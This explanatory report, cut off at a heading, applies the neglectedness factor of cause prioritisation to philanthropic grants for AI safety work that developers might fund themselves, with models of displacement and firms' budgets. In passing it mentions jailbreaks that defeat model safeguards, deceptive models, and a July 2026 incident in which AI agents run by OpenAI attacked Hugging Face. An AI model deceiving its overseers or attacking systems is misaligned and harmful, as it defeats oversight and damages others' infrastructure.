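# Neglectedness and philanthropic funding for AI safety work that firms would also pay for

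## How neglectedness is scored and what a grant's counterfactual is

Neglectedness measures how few resources already go to a problem. Donors trying to do the most good with a limited budget use it to choose between causes such as malaria, factory farming and the risks of advanced AI. They combine it with estimates of how much a problem matters and how far extra money would go towards solving it. The measure is fairly easy to apply when only charities and governments are already working on a problem. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, companies also pay for part of the work, and it is less obvious how a donor should count their spending.

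Suppose a nonprofit asks a donor for $1 million to build a tool that tests AI models for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A developer, a company that trains the most capable ("frontier") AI models, might build the same tool itself. It might also buy one from a vendor, a company that sells safety tools or services to developers or users of AI.

The donor cares about the cost-effectiveness of the marginal dollar, which is how much good the next dollar would do on top of what others already spend. This can be low even in a field where past money did a lot of good. The donor also needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a grant pays for a safety tool. If nobody else would have built the tool, the grant's effect is the tool itself. If an AI developer would have built it a year later, the effect is one year of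 earlier use, plus whatever the developer does with the money it saves.

### The three factors

For most problems nobody can observe the good that an extra dollar does, so donors break the quantity into parts that they can estimate. Holden Karnofsky developed the usual breakdown around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now has the name Coefficient Giving. The history appears in the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement; the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted. It has three ratios:

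- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the middle units. "Percentage of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, and "percentage increase in resources" is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third. The product is good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wanted to know.

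80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has the same structure, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. It defines solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling effort would solve.

If a problem already receives *R* dollars a year, one more dollar raises its resources by the fraction 1/*R*. This third ratio is the standard score for neglectedness, and a donor can calculate it from a budget figure without knowing anything about the work itself.

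### Why current spending should matter at all

The usual justification for considering neglectedness is diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children. It is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor.

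The common working assumption is that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt argued for this in a series of essays that included *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He reasons that a field usually contains many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each order and no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good solving it does. Solving the problems at each successive order of magnitude then takes about ten times the resources of the last and yields about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt also cites some data that fit this pattern. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources behind it grew exponentially, though he grants that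 the cause is unclear.

Write the total value of work on a problem as *k* ln *R*, where *k* is a constant for that problem. Add a small sum *d* to the budget. The value rises by

*k* ln(*R* + *d*) − *k* ln *R* = *k* ln(1 + *d*/*R*),

which is very nearly *k* × *d*/*R* when *d* is small next to *R*. Divide by *d*, and the marginal dollar is worth *k*/*R*. (In calculus terms, *k*/*R* is the derivative of *k* ln *R*.) Take two problems with the same *k*, one receiving $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. The next dollar does a hundred times as much good in the first.

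A comment thread under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the same forum, shows how much of this depends on assuming logarithmic returns. Let *u*(*R*) be the good done by *R* dollars, *u*′(*R*) the good done by the next dollar, and *U* the good from solving the whole problem. If importance is *U* and neglectedness is 1/*R*, tractability must be *R* × *u*′(*R*)/*U* for the product of the three to equal *u*′(*R*). Under logarithmic returns, *R* × *u*′(*R*) is a constant, *k*, so tractability stays the same however much others spend, and the effect of crowding appears only in the neglectedness term, 1/*R*.

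If returns are constant instead, tractability grows in proportion to *R* and exactly cancels the 1/*R*, so the amount others have already spent doesn't affect what the next dollar buys. The post's example is a huge pile of trash in a back yard, where the fiftieth load costs about as much to haul away as the first.

Returns can also increase for a while. One commenter on the post gives the example of the search for a COVID vaccine in early 2020, when nobody had yet spent anything on it. Going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of success, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The same commenter describes logarithmic returns as essentially an "ignorance prior", which someone who knows little about a problem's structure can assume but should drop on learning more. Cotton-Barratt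 expects the logarithmic approximation to fail near the beginning and the end of a field. The EA Forum's entry mentions a later framework by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that also covers constant and increasing returns, because it replaces neglectedness with a more general factor for how existing work changes the value of further work.

With the jailbreak tool, a donor does know something about the problem's structure. Half the money may buy half a tool, which is worth close to nothing, and a second tool that does the same job adds little to the first. Cotton-Barratt's argument, which concerns fields that contain many dissimilar problems, gives a donor some reason to think that a dollar achieves more in a small field than in a large one. It is much less useful for judging a single project that somebody else may be about to finish.

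### Scoring a problem

Spending differs so much between causes that 80,000 Hours puts it on a logarithmic scale. By its figures the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, a ratio of more than a thousand. On the scale two points stand for a factor of ten:

| Neglectedness score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
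| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

When money and staff give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because it reflects where most of the resources are. It is also reluctant to give very high scores, so without a thorough search it assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million.

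Technical AI safety can serve as an example. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. This is only a starting figure, because it covers one funder and includes some spending that a strict definition would leave out.

The sum is $351 million, or 3.51 times the $100 million that scores 6 on the neglectedness scale. Each factor of ten lowers the score by two points, so the score is 6 − 2 × log₁₀(3.51), or about 4.9. Rough inputs make little difference, since the score would fall by only 0.6 if other donors gave as much again. Whether to include company budgets is a larger question, because 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning resources spent with the conscious aim of solving the problem.

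For illustration, suppose that solving the problem would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, which earns 14 points for scale on the rubric. Suppose also that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem, which earns 4 points for solvability. Adding these to the neglectedness score gives a total of about 22.9. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

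The same inputs give an answer for the donor's $1 million without any points. The grant would raise a $351 million budget by 0.28%. If a 100% increase solves 1% of the problem, a 0.28% increase solves about 0.0028% of it, and 0.0028% of one percentage point is a reduction in extinction risk of roughly one in 3.5 million. (This spreads the benefit evenly over the doubling. With logarithmic returns the first dollars do better than the average of the doubling, by a factor of about 1.4.)

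Few people would trust the last figure much, and 80,000 Hours recommends using the scores only to compare problems. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by 4 points or more, and treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call. A problem with the same scale and solvability as the one above, but with $3.5 million a year spent on it, would score 4 points higher because of neglectedness alone.

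Differences in neglectedness drive many rankings of problems, because scale is the only other input that varies widely. The 80,000 Hours rubric allows tractability to vary by four orders of magnitude, but *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for about two. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times as tractable would be more or less solved after one doubling, which is rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance, and most problems that people can solve in principle are easier than that. If this is right, a donor who misjudges neglectedness by a factor of a hundred can't count on tractability to correct the ranking.

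The score also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Jailbreak testing receives less money than technical AI safety as a whole, so it scores as more neglected, but solving it would also do less good. A donor who combines the budget of the narrow problem with the importance of the broad one will get a total that is wrong for both.

### Three things people mean by neglected

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, pointed out that people may use "neglected" to mean any of three things about a cause: that extra resources would let more promising interventions go ahead, that the donor cares about it much more than the rest of society does, or that few people or dollars are devoted to it now. This report has so far used the third sense, as in the table above.

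Room for promising interventions is close to what the donor wants to know, since it is nearly a measure of expected value. Oesterheld regards the other two as proxies for it, and he expects that most people use them in practice because they are easier to measure. But they are hard to convert back into room for promising interventions, because diminishing-returns curves differ between fields. Ten million dollars may fund all the good opportunities in one field and only a small fraction of them in another.

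The three meanings of neglectedness can give different answers for the jailbreak tool. Developers may spend heavily on resisting jailbreaks, in which case the problem is not neglected as measured by current resources. They may do so to protect their sales and reputations, while the donor worries about a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who are not their customers. In that case, the donor cares more about the problem than the developers do. Whether there is room for this particular tool depends on what the developers have already built and plan to build, which the donor cannot determine from their total budget or motives alone.

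Funders' own criteria mix different meanings of neglectedness. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* prefers causes that receive less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists", which concerns current resources, but it also looks for parts of a cause that get little support relative to their importance. In *Our Funding Criteria*, Coefficient Giving's biomedical team compares public and private funding with the burden of a disease. This comparison is sensible, but the ratio already includes importance, so a donor who multiplies it by importance will count importance twice.

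### How much others spend, and how their spending would change

Current resources and the donor's values describe the world before the grant. Estimating the grant's counterfactual also requires knowing what other funders would do differently because of it. Alongside its spending table, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets or governments can be expected to solve the problem, and how likely someone else is to step in if you don't. It also warns that low spending is a good sign only when others neglect the area for bad reasons. A score based only on current spending doesn't reflect the answers to these questions.

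In research, the other party often steps in later. Cotton-Barratt's estimates centre on the idea that people will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. Average value would be the right measure only if work left undone today could never be done later.

Current spending in a field can be a poor guide to how much work a grant will add, as two invented cases show. Suppose a donor is considering a $1 million grant to build a safety tool. In the first case, developers spend $200 million a year on defences against jailbreaks, but their budgets for the year are fixed and none of them plans to build the tool. The grant adds a full $1 million of work, even though the field looks crowded. In the second case, nobody has spent anything on the tool's task, so the field looks neglected, but a developer has scheduled the tool for next quarter and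 cancels it on hearing that the donor will pay. The grant may get the tool built a few months sooner, but it otherwise adds no work on that task, and its remaining value depends on what the developer does with the $1 million it saves.

Economists call the second case crowding out. A plainer word is displacement, which means that someone else spends less on a task because a grant pays for it. A grant can also have leverage, which means that it raises someone else's spending. For example, a developer that receives a working tool for free might hire engineers to run it and fix the problems it finds.

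The derivation of *k*/*R* assumed that a dollar from the donor raises total resources by one dollar. If a developer withdraws 80 cents in response, resources rise by only 20 cents, and the donor has bought a fifth of the extra work that the formula implies, not counting whatever the developer does with the 80 cents. Even a donor who knew *R* exactly would not know whether total resources would rise by 20 cents, a dollar or more.

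## Two ways to count firms' spending in the score

Companies spend money on AI safety for their own reasons, and a donor who uses the neglectedness score has to decide how to count that spending. 80,000 Hours leaves indirect spending out of the score and lowers its tractability estimate to compensate. Another approach is to ask why companies spend so much or so little on a piece of work, and to treat low spending as a good sign only if the reason is unrelated to how useful the work is.

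### Leaving indirect effort out and lowering tractability

Indirect effort means resources that help with a problem but are spent for another reason, such as profit. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Little money goes directly to research on preventing its causes, but biomedical research as a whole is far larger and probably produces most of the progress against ageing. It is hard to measure how much of this wider effort is relevant, so the neglectedness score usually excludes it.

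If for-profit companies have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem, so the adjustment should lower the tractability score.

A single company can contribute both direct and indirect effort. Work by a developer's safety team to prevent catastrophes is direct, while the developer's spending on making its chatbot reliable enough to sell is indirect, even if some of the results also help prevent catastrophes.

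A small model shows how big the adjustment can be. (The model and its figures are an illustration, not something 80,000 Hours has published.) Let *D* be direct spending on a problem, let *F* be what firms spend on related work for commercial reasons, and let *w* be the relevance of the firms' work. A relevance of 0.3 means that a firm's dollar does as much for the problem as 30 cents of direct spending. With logarithmic returns, the total value of the work is

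*k* ln(*D* + *wF*),

and the next dollar of direct spending is worth *k*/(*D* + *wF*).

Suppose *D* is $100 million, *F* is $1 billion and *w* is 0.3. Effective spending is then $400 million, and the next direct dollar is worth *k*/$400 million. A donor who scores only direct effort but forgets to adjust tractability will get *k*/$100 million, which is four times too high. That is an error of 2 × log₁₀(4), or about 1.2 points, on the neglectedness scale.

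The donor can correct this in either of two ways:

- Count only direct effort. Neglectedness is 1/*D*, and importance times tractability is *k* × *D*/(*D* + *wF*), which is *k*/4 here.
- Count all effort, weighted by relevance. Neglectedness is 1/(*D* + *wF*), and importance times tractability is *k*.

Both products equal *k*/(*D* + *wF*). 80,000 Hours accepts either method and expects them to give roughly the same answer if the donor is consistent. The methods match exactly for a very small grant, but the rubric is based on a full doubling. Doubling *D* raises effective spending from $400 million to $500 million, which is worth *k* ln(1.25), a bit less than a third of the *k* ln(2) from doubling all effective spending. The donor would therefore deduct about 1.0 points for tractability instead of 1.2, a difference that hardly matters given how rough the scores are.

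Mixing the methods is a worse mistake. A donor who includes the firms' weighted spending in the neglectedness score, and also lowers tractability because firms have tried many approaches, counts the firms twice. The result is *k*/$1.6 billion, which is four times too low. Including the firms' whole budget without discounting it for relevance gives *k*/$1.1 billion, which is 2.75 times too low.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating *w*. With the same *D* and *F*, the error from leaving tractability unadjusted varies as follows:

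| Relevance of firms' work (*w*) | Effective spending | Marginal value overstated by a factor of | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $120 million | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | $200 million | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | $400 million | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | $1 billion | 10 | 2.0 |

None of these errors is as large as the 4-point gap at which 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking. Firms' relevant spending would have to be 99 times direct spending to produce a gap that large by itself. So a donor who ignores firms will probably still rank very different problems correctly. An error of a factor of four matters more to a grantmaker choosing between two projects of similar quality.

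### How much academic work counts

The best example of a dispute about relevance concerns universities. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech objected in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that counts like this leave out much useful work by people who don't think of themselves as working on the problem. An academic who makes image classifiers robust to noise, for instance, may contribute to controlling much more advanced systems.

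Leech started from a rough figure of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant, by adding two parts:

- the share of work on capabilities × the part of it that overlaps with short-term safety × the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety
- the share of work on short-term safety × the part of it that overlaps with long-term safety

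Finally, he assumed that a unit of this adjacent work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at controlling advanced AI, which corresponds to a *w* of 0.2 for the work that passed the filter. Even so, he estimated that academics contributed at least on the same order as effective altruists, among whom he counted the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Leech had high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in the particular numbers.

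Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Leech's discount was probably too small. He thought that alignment requires focused attention and that people with other aims will probably not help much with the core problems. He estimated that the explicit work made up about 70% of the total by value.

If academics contribute as much as the explicit effort, effective resources are twice the direct resources, and ignoring academics overstates the score by 0.6 points. If explicit work is 70% of the total, effective resources are 1/0.7, or 1.43, times the direct resources, and the overstatement is 0.3 points. On these assumptions the two views differ by only 0.3 points, although Leech was looking for a lower bound and the true academic contribution could be much larger.

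Vojta Kovařík was less sure of the discount. He wondered how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know about the risk it might reduce. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. Those losses correspond to the 0.9 and 0.02 in the table above, and the marginal value differs by a factor of about eight between them.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted Leech's central point but noted that it applies to most of the problems his organisation compares. If every problem receives three times as much indirect help as direct effort, every score falls by 1.2 points and the ranking stays the same. AI safety should move down the ranking only if it gets more indirect help relative to direct effort than other problems do. Todd expected the effect to be larger for causes that appear very small, as the model implies. Indirect help worth $300 million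 multiplies the effective resources of a $10 million field by 31, but those of a $1 billion field by 1.3.

Leech answered that the absolute level matters too, because people planning safety work need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them. The two replies suit different decisions. Todd's works well for someone choosing between AI safety and climate change, but it offers little help to a donor who has already chosen AI safety, because indirect effort varies so much between tasks within the field.

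One commenter, who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics, made this point about commercial work. He and his colleagues had to build extra models to catch unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part. He argued that every major company deploying machine learning had similar robustness problems and strong incentives to solve them, so Leech's focus on academia had missed a lot. He also thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI models did very little to reveal how they work mechanistically, and that tools for doing so were still very neglected. This is one practitioner's impression from several years ago, but it shows why a single value of *w* for a whole field can mislead.

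### When others' spending helps

Adding *wF* to *D* treats the firms' work as a partial substitute for the donor's. Some parts of AI safety may instead be complements, so that each is worth more when the other goes well. Another comment on Leech's post gives the example of alignment and robustness. If people need both to make AI safe, then heavy commercial spending on robustness does nothing to replace missing work on alignment, and may even make that work more valuable.

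Money and people can be complements too. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that a large injection of cash into an area wouldn't deter entrepreneurs from entering it. In reply, an 80,000 Hours staff member suggested that effective resources might equal funding^0.5 × talent^0.5. Under this formula, quadrupling the funding doubles what one more researcher adds and halves what one more dollar adds. If firms put a lot of money into a field, a donor might then do better by training researchers than by paying for more projects.

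The same critique describes problems that yield most of their value only when the work is complete, such as eliminating a disease or developing a vaccine. Suppose a breakthrough needs a fixed number of hours of work. The hard hours at the end and the easy ones at the start are all necessary, so every hour contributes equally and earlier spending doesn't make the next hour less valuable. A donor still needs to know whether others will finish without help, because if they will, an extra hour only makes the breakthrough happen sooner.

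Donny Feng argues in *Is neglectedness a reliable criterion for marginal impact?* (2026) that returns in many fields follow an S-shaped curve, with little benefit at first, then rapid growth, then a plateau. Solar power is his main example. Investment in renewable energy, mostly in solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more investment now lowers costs and helps build the grid storage and other industries that solar needs. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss a field just because it is crowded. But Feng doesn't estimate what one more donated dollar adds to hundreds of billions of commercial investment, and a donor would need that estimate to prefer solar to a smaller field.

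The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry cites Saulius Šimčikas's argument that a cause can also be too neglected, because the first people to work on something new have to pay the setup costs. In AI safety, a firm may already have paid some of those costs by building software or training specialists. A donor can benefit only if the firm shares that software or expertise.

Future spending is harder to include. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way of handling problems that will receive much more effort later, though it suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today. Its more recent guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with its estimate of fewer than 100 in 2017. This increase lowers neglectedness by at least two points on the staffing scale. Someone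 who used the 2017 score to value research that would only become useful today would have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Leech expected the economic incentive to solve safety problems to grow as AI systems become more capable, and legal liability to give firms a reason to prevent harms short of extinction. In the illustration, if *F* grew from $1 billion to $3 billion, effective spending would rise to $1 billion and the next direct dollar would be worth 40% of what it is now. This is a reason to fund work that has to happen early and to be cautious about funding work that firms will soon want for themselves.

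### Caring more than others do

All these adjustments start from the amount of effort and try to correct it. A donor can instead ask why a problem gets the amount of effort it does. 80,000 Hours mentions some bad reasons for neglect, and a particularly important one is that other people don't value the benefits.

Paul Christiano worked out how much this matters in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a set of research notes. Suppose that a donor cares *K* times as much as society about some output, such as less suffering among farmed animals, and otherwise has ordinary preferences. The argument has three steps:

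1. The donor would be equally happy with one unit of the output or with some basket of other goods. Society needs *K* units of the output before it is equally happy with that basket.
2. Society invests in many things with diminishing returns, and it shifts money between them until the last dollar in each buys the same value by its own standards. The basket therefore costs as much as *K* units of the output.
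3. For the price of one basket, the donor can buy *K* units of the output, each of which is worth a whole basket to the donor.

The donor's money is therefore *K* times as effective when spent on that output as on other things. For example, someone who cares ten times as much as most people about animal suffering should expect spending on it to be about ten times as effective, other things being equal.

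Christiano limits the factor of *K* to marginal opportunities, which society is almost but not quite willing to pay for, since an opportunity that nobody would seriously consider could be arbitrarily bad. He adds that society is not one person, so the right comparison is with the marginal investor in a cause, the person who cares least about it among those who fund it.

This last limit matters a lot in AI safety. A donor worried about human extinction may care about it a hundred times as much as the average taxpayer does. But if a project's next funder would be another philanthropist with the same worry, *K* is close to 1 and the donor has no special advantage. *K* may be large if the next funder would be a company protecting its sales.

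### Funders who know what they are doing

Christiano's argument assumes that other people allocate their money sensibly according to their own values. Effective altruists have a simple model of what this implies for neglectedness. In the model, the good that a cause does is (*p* + *u*) ln *r*, where *r* is what others spend on it, *p* is the part of its importance and tractability that the donor can see, and *u* is the part the donor can't. The next dollar is worth (*p* + *u*)/*r*.

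If other funders choose at random, their spending contains no information about *u*. The donor's best estimate of *u* is zero for every cause, so the expected value of the next dollar is *p*/*r*, and the standard score works as intended.

Now suppose that the other funders know *u*, share the donor's values and want to do as much good as possible. They will move money from causes where the next dollar does less good to causes where it does more, until (*p* + *u*)/*r* is equal across all the causes they fund. Suppose two of these causes look equally good to the donor, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. The next dollar does the same amount of good in both, because the larger cause is a hundred times better in ways the donor can't see. The standard score misses this and rates the next dollar a hundred times higher in the smaller cause. Causes with no funding are no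 better than the rest and may be much worse, since the other funders have considered them and chosen not to fund them.

Few real funders are like this. *Against neglectedness* finds that only four of 76 listed UK-based animal charities seem to focus on factory farming, which the author expects most effective altruists to consider by far the most important near-term animal issue. Where other funders have partly reliable information and partly similar values, low spending is still a good sign, but a weaker one than the formula 1/*r* implies. The donor can strengthen it by trying to predict how much of the shortfall comes from different values. That part doesn't reflect hidden defects in the work, so it deserves full weight.

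A developer usually knows more than a donor about which safety tools work on its own models, but it has different aims. It values a tool for the sales it gains or the losses it avoids, and much of the tool's benefit may go to people who will never be its customers.

As another invented illustration, suppose the total benefit of a task is *k* ln *r*, measured in dollars as the donor values it, and the firm captures a share *s* of it. The firm's own benefit is then *s* × *k* ln *r*. The firm will keep spending until its last dollar brings in just a dollar, which happens when *s* × *k*/*r* = 1. The next dollar is then worth *k*/*r*, or 1/*s*, to the donor.

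For example, suppose a firm spends $10 million on jailbreak filters and captures half of the benefit, because customers want them. The next dollar spent on filters is worth $2. Suppose it also spends $10 million on tests for a rare catastrophic failure and captures only a fiftieth of the benefit. The next dollar spent on those tests is worth $50, although both tasks have the same neglectedness. If the firm spent $200 million on a third task and again captured a fiftieth of the benefit, the next dollar would still be worth $50, but the task would look twenty times as crowded as the filters.

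In this model, the value of the next dollar depends on how much of the benefit the firm captures, not on how much it spends. If a firm spends little on commercially useful safety work, a donor should therefore doubt that more of it is worth funding. The firm knows the technology and would get most of the benefit, yet it has decided that more work isn't worth the money. Low spending is much weaker evidence against work that would bring the firm almost nothing.

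Estimating *s* is not easy, but Christiano suggests a method for society that a donor could adapt to firms. To estimate how much society would pay to prevent a disaster that would destroy $1 billion of property and kill a thousand people, one can look at what it pays elsewhere to protect property and save lives. For a firm, the donor would add up the likely fines, damages and lost sales, and compare the total with the full harm from the disaster. Firms also make mistakes, lack skilled staff and rush to release products before competitors, so some commercially useful work may go undone even when *s* is high.

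### Neglected solutions inside crowded problems

A company may spend heavily on a problem and still ignore one of the best ways of solving it. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023), Linda Linsefors proposes that donors measure how much money goes to a solution instead of to the whole problem. In her example, funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that amount on limiting the damage, for instance by finding foods people could produce without sunlight in a nuclear winter.

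Linsefors admits that solutions are harder to list than problems, and some of the best may be ones nobody has thought of yet. It is also easy to misjudge how much funding a solution already has. Her post describes rainforest protection as a neglected response to climate change, but a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions like this.

The choice of boundary can change the answer. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, was interviewing at a startup that made sensors from aptamers, molecules that recognise other molecules. The company had almost no competition among makers of aptamer sensors, but heavy competition from every other company that sold laboratory tests. He concluded that a neglected solution to a crowded problem deserves some suspicion, because people are more likely to have passed it over for a good reason.

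The same thing can happen with the donor's jailbreak tool. Developers may not use its testing method because they already get the same protection from a different one. If so, their spending on the other method is a close substitute, and *w* is near 1. A donor who defines the area too narrowly to include that method will miss this and conclude that the tool is highly neglected. The value-based approach has an equivalent problem, since the donor must decide whether developers ignore the tool because it mainly protects outsiders or because they have something better.

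### What happens after the grant

Both approaches count spending as it stands before the donor gives anything, so neither captures displacement. In the formula *k*/(*D* + *wF*), the firms' spending *F* is fixed, even if a developer would change its spending in response to the grant.

Asking why firms pass work over doesn't solve this either. The firm in the example wanted to spend $10 million on tests for a catastrophic failure, because beyond that point another dollar would not pay for itself. Suppose a donor gives $5 million for the same tests before the firm sets its budget. If the donor's tests are just as useful to the firm, the firm needs to spend only $5 million of its own to reach the same point. Total spending stays at $10 million, and the donor has bought none of the extra testing that was worth $50 per dollar. If the firm has already committed its $10 million and can't take it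 back, the total rises to $15 million and the donor's money buys the extra testing.

The firm captures a fiftieth of the benefit in both cases, and the task has the same neglectedness score. Feng notes that a grant can also increase other funders' spending, since it may attract donors to a little-known field. To value the $5 million, the donor has to estimate how much the firm and other funders would spend on the tests with and without the grant.

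## The view that grants for commercially useful safety work achieve little

Some effective altruists think that developers respond to most grants for commercially useful safety work by cutting their own spending on it. Safety work is commercially useful if it raises a firm's profit, by making the product better or by reducing losses from lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. If a developer does cut its spending, the grant has mostly saved the developer money, which it may use to build more capable AI faster.

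The argument begins with how a developer divides its budget between safety and capabilities, meaning what its AI systems can do. If the next dollar of safety work would bring in more profit than the next dollar of capabilities work, the developer will move money into safety. Each further safety project brings in less, and the developer stops when the next dollar would earn the same in either area.

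If a donor pays for some of the projects near the top of that list, the safety projects that remain are less profitable, so the developer moves money into capabilities until the returns on both are equal again. Much of the safety work the donor paid for would have happened anyway.

The same reasoning applies to careers. Someone who joins a developer to train models not to take harmful actions fills a job that the developer would otherwise have given to somebody else. If the recruit is very talented and accepts less pay than an equally good outsider would, the developer saves money. A nonprofit that publishes a substitute for developers' own work saves them more, because they don't pay for the work at all and several may use it.

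Supporters of this view suggest that donors use a rough test: whether an AI company could produce something similar within a couple of months. If it could, they argue, a grant for the work is worth much less than it looks.

### What the argument exempts and concedes

The argument is weak where developers have no commercial reason to do the work. Its supporters recommend policy advocacy and research on how countries could verify that others comply with an AI treaty. They also exempt from the argument ambitious research on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) that may only become useful for much more advanced systems.

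Only a few firms sell large language models, and they get most of the benefit from methods that stop those models from producing racist text, so they will pay for such methods themselves. By contrast, a theory of how very advanced agents make decisions might apply to many kinds of future AI, but nobody can easily charge for it. Most safety research falls between these extremes.

Policy advocacy has a similar problem, because technology companies can respond to a campaign by lobbying harder. Supporters plausibly reply that the public distrusts these companies, and that the extra lobbying at least costs them money and will have diminishing returns. But the possible loss is larger than in research. A developer that withdraws its own safety money can at worst cancel the donor's contribution, while a company that spends two dollars on lobbying for every dollar of advocacy might leave the donor's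 side worse off than before.

Supporters also concede that people who care about catastrophes may do safety work better than the staff a developer would otherwise have hired. For instance, they may refuse to fix only the visible symptoms of a problem when that would leave a deceptive model in place. Supporters accept that some developers may spend more on preventing extinction than their profits justify, and that the money a grant frees up probably does limited harm because safety budgets are small. A donor who trusts a particular developer to use that money well could even count it as a benefit.

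Supporters of this view do not claim that past donors often funded work that developers would have paid for anyway. Until recently, developers had little commercial reason to do work relevant to human extinction, so grants had little developer spending to displace. Supporters think this changed in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Even if developers' incentives changed then, that would not establish how much their budgets changed.

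### A developer with a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100, spends 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities, and wants to keep those proportions. One profit function that leads to this choice is

10 ln *S* + 90 ln *C*,

where *S* is all the safety work the developer benefits from, whoever pays for it, and *C* is its capabilities spending. The next dollar earns 10/*S* in safety and 90/*C* in capabilities. At 10 and 90, both are equal to 1.

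A donor then adds 5 of safety work identical to the developer's own. If the developer changed nothing, *S* would be 15 and the next dollar spent on safety would earn only 0.67. The developer therefore moves money out of safety. Counting the grant, it now has 105 of resources, which it divides in its usual proportions, with 10.5 for safety and 94.5 for capabilities. The donor has already supplied 5 of the 10.5, so the developer supplies 5.5. The donor's 5 increases safety work by only 0.5, and the other 4.5 in effect goes to capabilities.

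The developer can't withdraw more than it was spending, so larger grants work differently:

| Grant | Developer's own safety spending | Total safety spending | Capabilities spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 94.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 99 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 11.1 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

Up to a grant of about 11.1, each dollar adds ten cents of safety work. Beyond that, the developer has no safety money left to move to other uses, so each further dollar adds a full dollar. A grant of 20 therefore raises safety work by 10. This reverses the usual pattern of diminishing returns, because the first dollars achieve the least.

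A grant can displace at most what the developer would have spent on the same task, which may be far less than its whole safety budget. If the donor's 5 pays for a kind of test on which the developer was spending only 2, and no other safety work can replace that test, the developer can withdraw at most 2, so at least 3 of the grant is extra.

The result changes if the developer can raise as much capital as it likes. It then cuts its own safety spending by the full amount of any grant up to 10, like the firm with the catastrophic-failure tests, so total safety spending stays at 10. But capabilities spending also stays at 90, because the developer was already funding every capabilities project it expected to pay for itself. The money it saves goes to shareholders, or it raises less capital.

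The two complaints about such a grant, that it adds no safety work and that it speeds up AI development, don't both fully apply to the same developer. If a developer is short of capital, the grant mostly speeds up development but also adds a little safety work. If a developer has easy access to capital, it cuts its own safety spending by the full amount of the grant, but the savings don't speed up its development.

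A small increase in safety work can still do a lot of good. If a firm captures only a fiftieth of the benefit of its tests for a catastrophic failure, as in the earlier example, another dollar of testing is worth about $50 to the donor. A $5 grant that adds only 50 cents of testing then does about $25 of good. If the other $4.50 goes to capabilities, the grant does more good than harm unless each of those dollars causes more than about $5.60 of damage. For jailbreak filters, where the firm captures half the benefit, the same $5 grant does only about $1 of good. The argument that grants achieve little is therefore strongest for work that is mainly useful to the firm, which is the kind its supporters have in mind.

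### The neutrality theorem

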